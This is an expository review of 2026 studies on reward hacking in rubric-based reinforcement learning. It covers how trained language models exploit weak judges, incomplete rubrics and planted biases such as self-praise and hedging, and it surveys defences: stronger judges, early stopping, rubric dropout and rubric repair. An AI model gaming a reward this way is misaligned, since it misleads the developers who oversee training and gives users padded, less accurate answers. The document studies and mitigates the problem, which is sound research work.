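In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench when its training reward came from rubric scores rather than a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tested recognise the better of two answers, and small judges improved most.

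However, in the best variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of using the formula. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the reward and the HealthBench grades, so part of the gain could have come from exploiting that judge. A 7% gain on multiple-choice science questions is better evidence of real improvement, because a persuasive tone can't make a wrong choice count as correct.

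### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies exploit rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and on science questions, each with its own rubric, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the model's answers before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

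Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge has begun to credit ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same four, the rate is 40%. The rate counts only new credits so that it reflects what training is teaching the policy. It is probably an underestimate, because rejection must be unanimous and one lenient panel member can clear a wrong credit.

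| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same climb of about 25 percentage points in medicine under the weak judge, so the problem is not limited to very small models.

The answers also got worse later in training. In medicine, the panel's own reward for the policy trained on the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450. The rising rate could mean that real improvements had run out, leaving the judge's random errors as a larger share of the new credits, but that would not by itself explain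 the decline in the answers.

The strong judge's 15% to 21% is harder to interpret, because the panel may not be more accurate than that judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. So some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. The comparison also doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge, because the answers it used came from older GPT-4 models.

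### Three families of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four training runs. They had one language model explain why the judge had gone wrong in each case and another sort the explanations. The errors fell into three types, which the table illustrates with invented criteria for the student's question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Passage that the judge wrongly accepts |
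|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Suggests talking to the friend first and giving her a deadline | "You could talk to her first." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says that silence may cost other students marks | "Think about everyone your choice affects." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Gives the student a way to check for favouritism | "Imagine how your friend would feel if you reported her." |

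In one form of loose matching, the judge accepts a related concept in place of the one in the criterion. For example, it sometimes accepts imagining the friend's feelings when the criterion calls for imagining her as a stranger. Both exercises involve taking another point of view, but imagining her feelings is more likely to strengthen the student's favouritism than to reveal it.

More often, the judge accepts a passage because it is on the right topic. "Friendship can cloud our judgment" is about favouritism, but gives the student no way to check for it. This error made up 21.1% of wrong credits, compared with about 8% for related concepts.

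Loose matching may be even more common with values. One of the medical criteria requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge can look for that exact claim, but a criterion such as "considers fairness to others" gives it little more than a topic to look for. If judges tend to score a similar, more familiar value in place of an unfamiliar one, they could do so on every criterion in a rubric made of value words.

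The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A stronger judge therefore makes these errors less often but doesn't seem to make different kinds. A rubric designer can leave less room for them by splitting compound criteria and asking for a specific statement instead of a topic.

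### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained on the strong judge's scores with answers from the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

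The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-checking criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

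This pattern is a correlation, because the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. It is plausible, though, because listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

The 78.4% figure also calls for some caution. The judges without rubrics were still told to rate five named qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That second instruction describes the trained model's main fault, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original. And because the reference panel is made up of language models and no people compared the two sets of answers, any preference the panel's members share would go unnoticed.

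Even so, the result is a reason for caution with loosely specified values. Suppose an answer to the student meets all three criteria, then adds four paragraphs of moralising and wrongly claims that every university expels students who stay silent. A flawless judge would still give it the full reward, because no criterion forbids either fault. The less a rubric specifies about a value, the more a policy can get wrong without losing reward, and improving the judge does not change that. Negative weights, as in *MoReBench*, help only with faults that whoever writes the rubric foresees.

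A criterion can also reward the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no trials of prevention. A model-written rubric gave points for expressing no uncertainty and for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer that did both scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

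Across 11 models that wrote rubrics, such exploits succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. These rates depend heavily on the set-up of the model that checked for violations. Changing only that set-up moved the rate from 33% to 76% for one set of 45 rubrics and answers. The ivermectin case doesn't depend on the exact rate, though. A rubric for moral advice that requires a clear recommendation could penalise an honest answer such as "it depends on the course rules" in the same way.

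### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the biases themselves in an environment called CHERRL. The policy's reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

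reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers could track the rubric score and the bonus separately. They dated the onset of reward hacking to the step at which the full reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

The eight runs covered four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, exploited the planted bias in six of the runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

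To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and asked whether the feature tended to appear in good answers:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the share of good answers with the feature and q is the share of other answers with it. If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others end warmly, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.11, or about 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor answers.

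| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed structure | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy discovered a bias toward a feature sooner when that feature was more strongly associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the policy soon produces it often enough to benefit from the bonus. Self-praise appeared mainly in poor answers, so learning to answer well initially discouraged it.

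Six runs of one small model can't establish a general rule. No planted feature had a ratio far above 1, so the table mostly shows that the policy takes longer to exploit a feature of poor answers. Rarity may also matter, and Wang and colleagues use it to explain the two runs in which the policy never found the bias.

Once a policy finds a bias, it seems to exploit it faster if it can easily produce the favored feature. When asked directly, the model produced the required words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the fixed structure only 66% of the time. The structure was also the only feature that spread slowly after onset.

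These results suggest that when a judge scores values and gives too much credit for hedging, a policy may start to exploit that bias early in training, though nobody has tested this directly. Good moral advice often admits uncertainty and considers several viewpoints, so hedges and phrases like "others may see this differently" probably accompany good answers. They are also easy to write, so the policy may start adding them while its answers are still improving in other ways and the developer has little reason for suspicion. One result from Mahmoud and colleagues is consistent with this. Criteria that asked for safety disclaimers gained more during training than any other type in their rubrics, with the share met rising from 25.6% to 60.4%.

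A developer could check the risk in advance by having ethics teachers rate a few hundred of the untrained policy's answers and calculating the odds ratio for hedging. If the ratio is well above 1, hedging is worth including among the edits used to test the judge.

### Stronger judges and better stopping points

Using a stronger judge has the clearest effect. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut the exploitation rate in medicine by more than half and reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale. In science, the loss fell from 1.65 to 0.31 points. But judges without the rubrics still preferred the original model in both subjects, so a stronger judge reduces the damage from an incomplete rubric without removing it.

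Another option is to stop training before the answers get worse. Since the training judge's score keeps rising, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and then measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

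The average is per token. The gap is normally negative because the answers are less probable without the rubric that prompted them. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. For three sizes of policy trained with the weak judge in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

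This signal measures how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubrics. The signal also depends on how the policy interprets the criteria. If a policy responds to "shows wisdom" by writing like the eloquent answer, the gap will close as the policy learns to write that way without being told.

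Developers can also inspect the answers as training proceeds. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for signs of reward hacking without access to the hidden bonus. It dated the onset of hacking to within 16 steps in five of six cases and to within 82 in the other. The researchers planted only one bias in each run, so real training logs would probably be harder to interpret.

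### Dropping criteria at random

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. A standard remedy for overfitting in neural networks is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely on any one of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, applied the same idea to criteria. At each training step, they removed a random share f of each rubric and scored all the answers to a question on what remained:

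reward = Σ mⱼwⱼcⱼ / Σ mⱼwⱼ

Here mⱼ is 1 if criterion j stays and 0 if it drops out. The average preference between two answers hardly changes, but the reward becomes noisier when an answer's advantage depends on one criterion. If each criterion drops out independently, and an answer leads its group by aⱼ points on criterion j, the variance of its total lead is

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ aⱼ²

Suppose f is 0.5 and an answer leads by 3 points. The variance of that lead is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 if it comes from a single criterion, but 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 if it comes from one point on each of three criteria. The policy therefore gets a less consistent signal for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for an answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work, not as an established mechanism.

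GPT-4o-mini was the judge while the Qwen models were trained, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to questions outside the training data. The table gives Claude's scores out of 100 for the models with 8 billion parameters, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

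Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria gave most of the benefit, while dropping 60% in medicine lowered the score to 27.7. Dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped.

The gains in medicine are also small compared with the differences between repeated runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the medical score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The gain of 7 points in science is more convincing, although it comes from a single run.

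Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward hedging and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, the reward for hedging disappears completely only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raises this to 50%. The stronger judge's scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout, but the largest gain came from the same unstable medical setting, where ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs.

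Value rubrics may often need this version, since "acknowledges complexity" and "considers both sides" reward nearly the same sentences. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it can only drop criteria from longer rubrics. The training rubrics had almost 30 on average, but the rubric for the student's question has only three, so the method would never drop any of them. It also can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

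### Repairing the rubric

Finding the missing criteria requires looking for answers that score well and shouldn't. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this search before training. A language model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. The same model, in separate roles, then confirms the fault and revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt.

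Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also kept their lead when the evaluation corrected for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. But GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, revise the rubric during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a good reference answer. If the policy seems to have exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick, and any answer that breaks an added rule gets zero reward. Of the methods they compared, only this one kept improving against the reference answers throughout 300 training steps. The method needs at least one trustworthy reference answer for every question, which is hard to supply when experts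 disagree about the value being scored.

Both methods also rely on a language model to identify bad answers that meet the rubric. For the student's question, that model would have to detect that an eloquent answer mentioning fairness, friendship and the course rules does not help the student decide. If the model favours eloquent answers, as the training judge does, it will not identify anything to fix.
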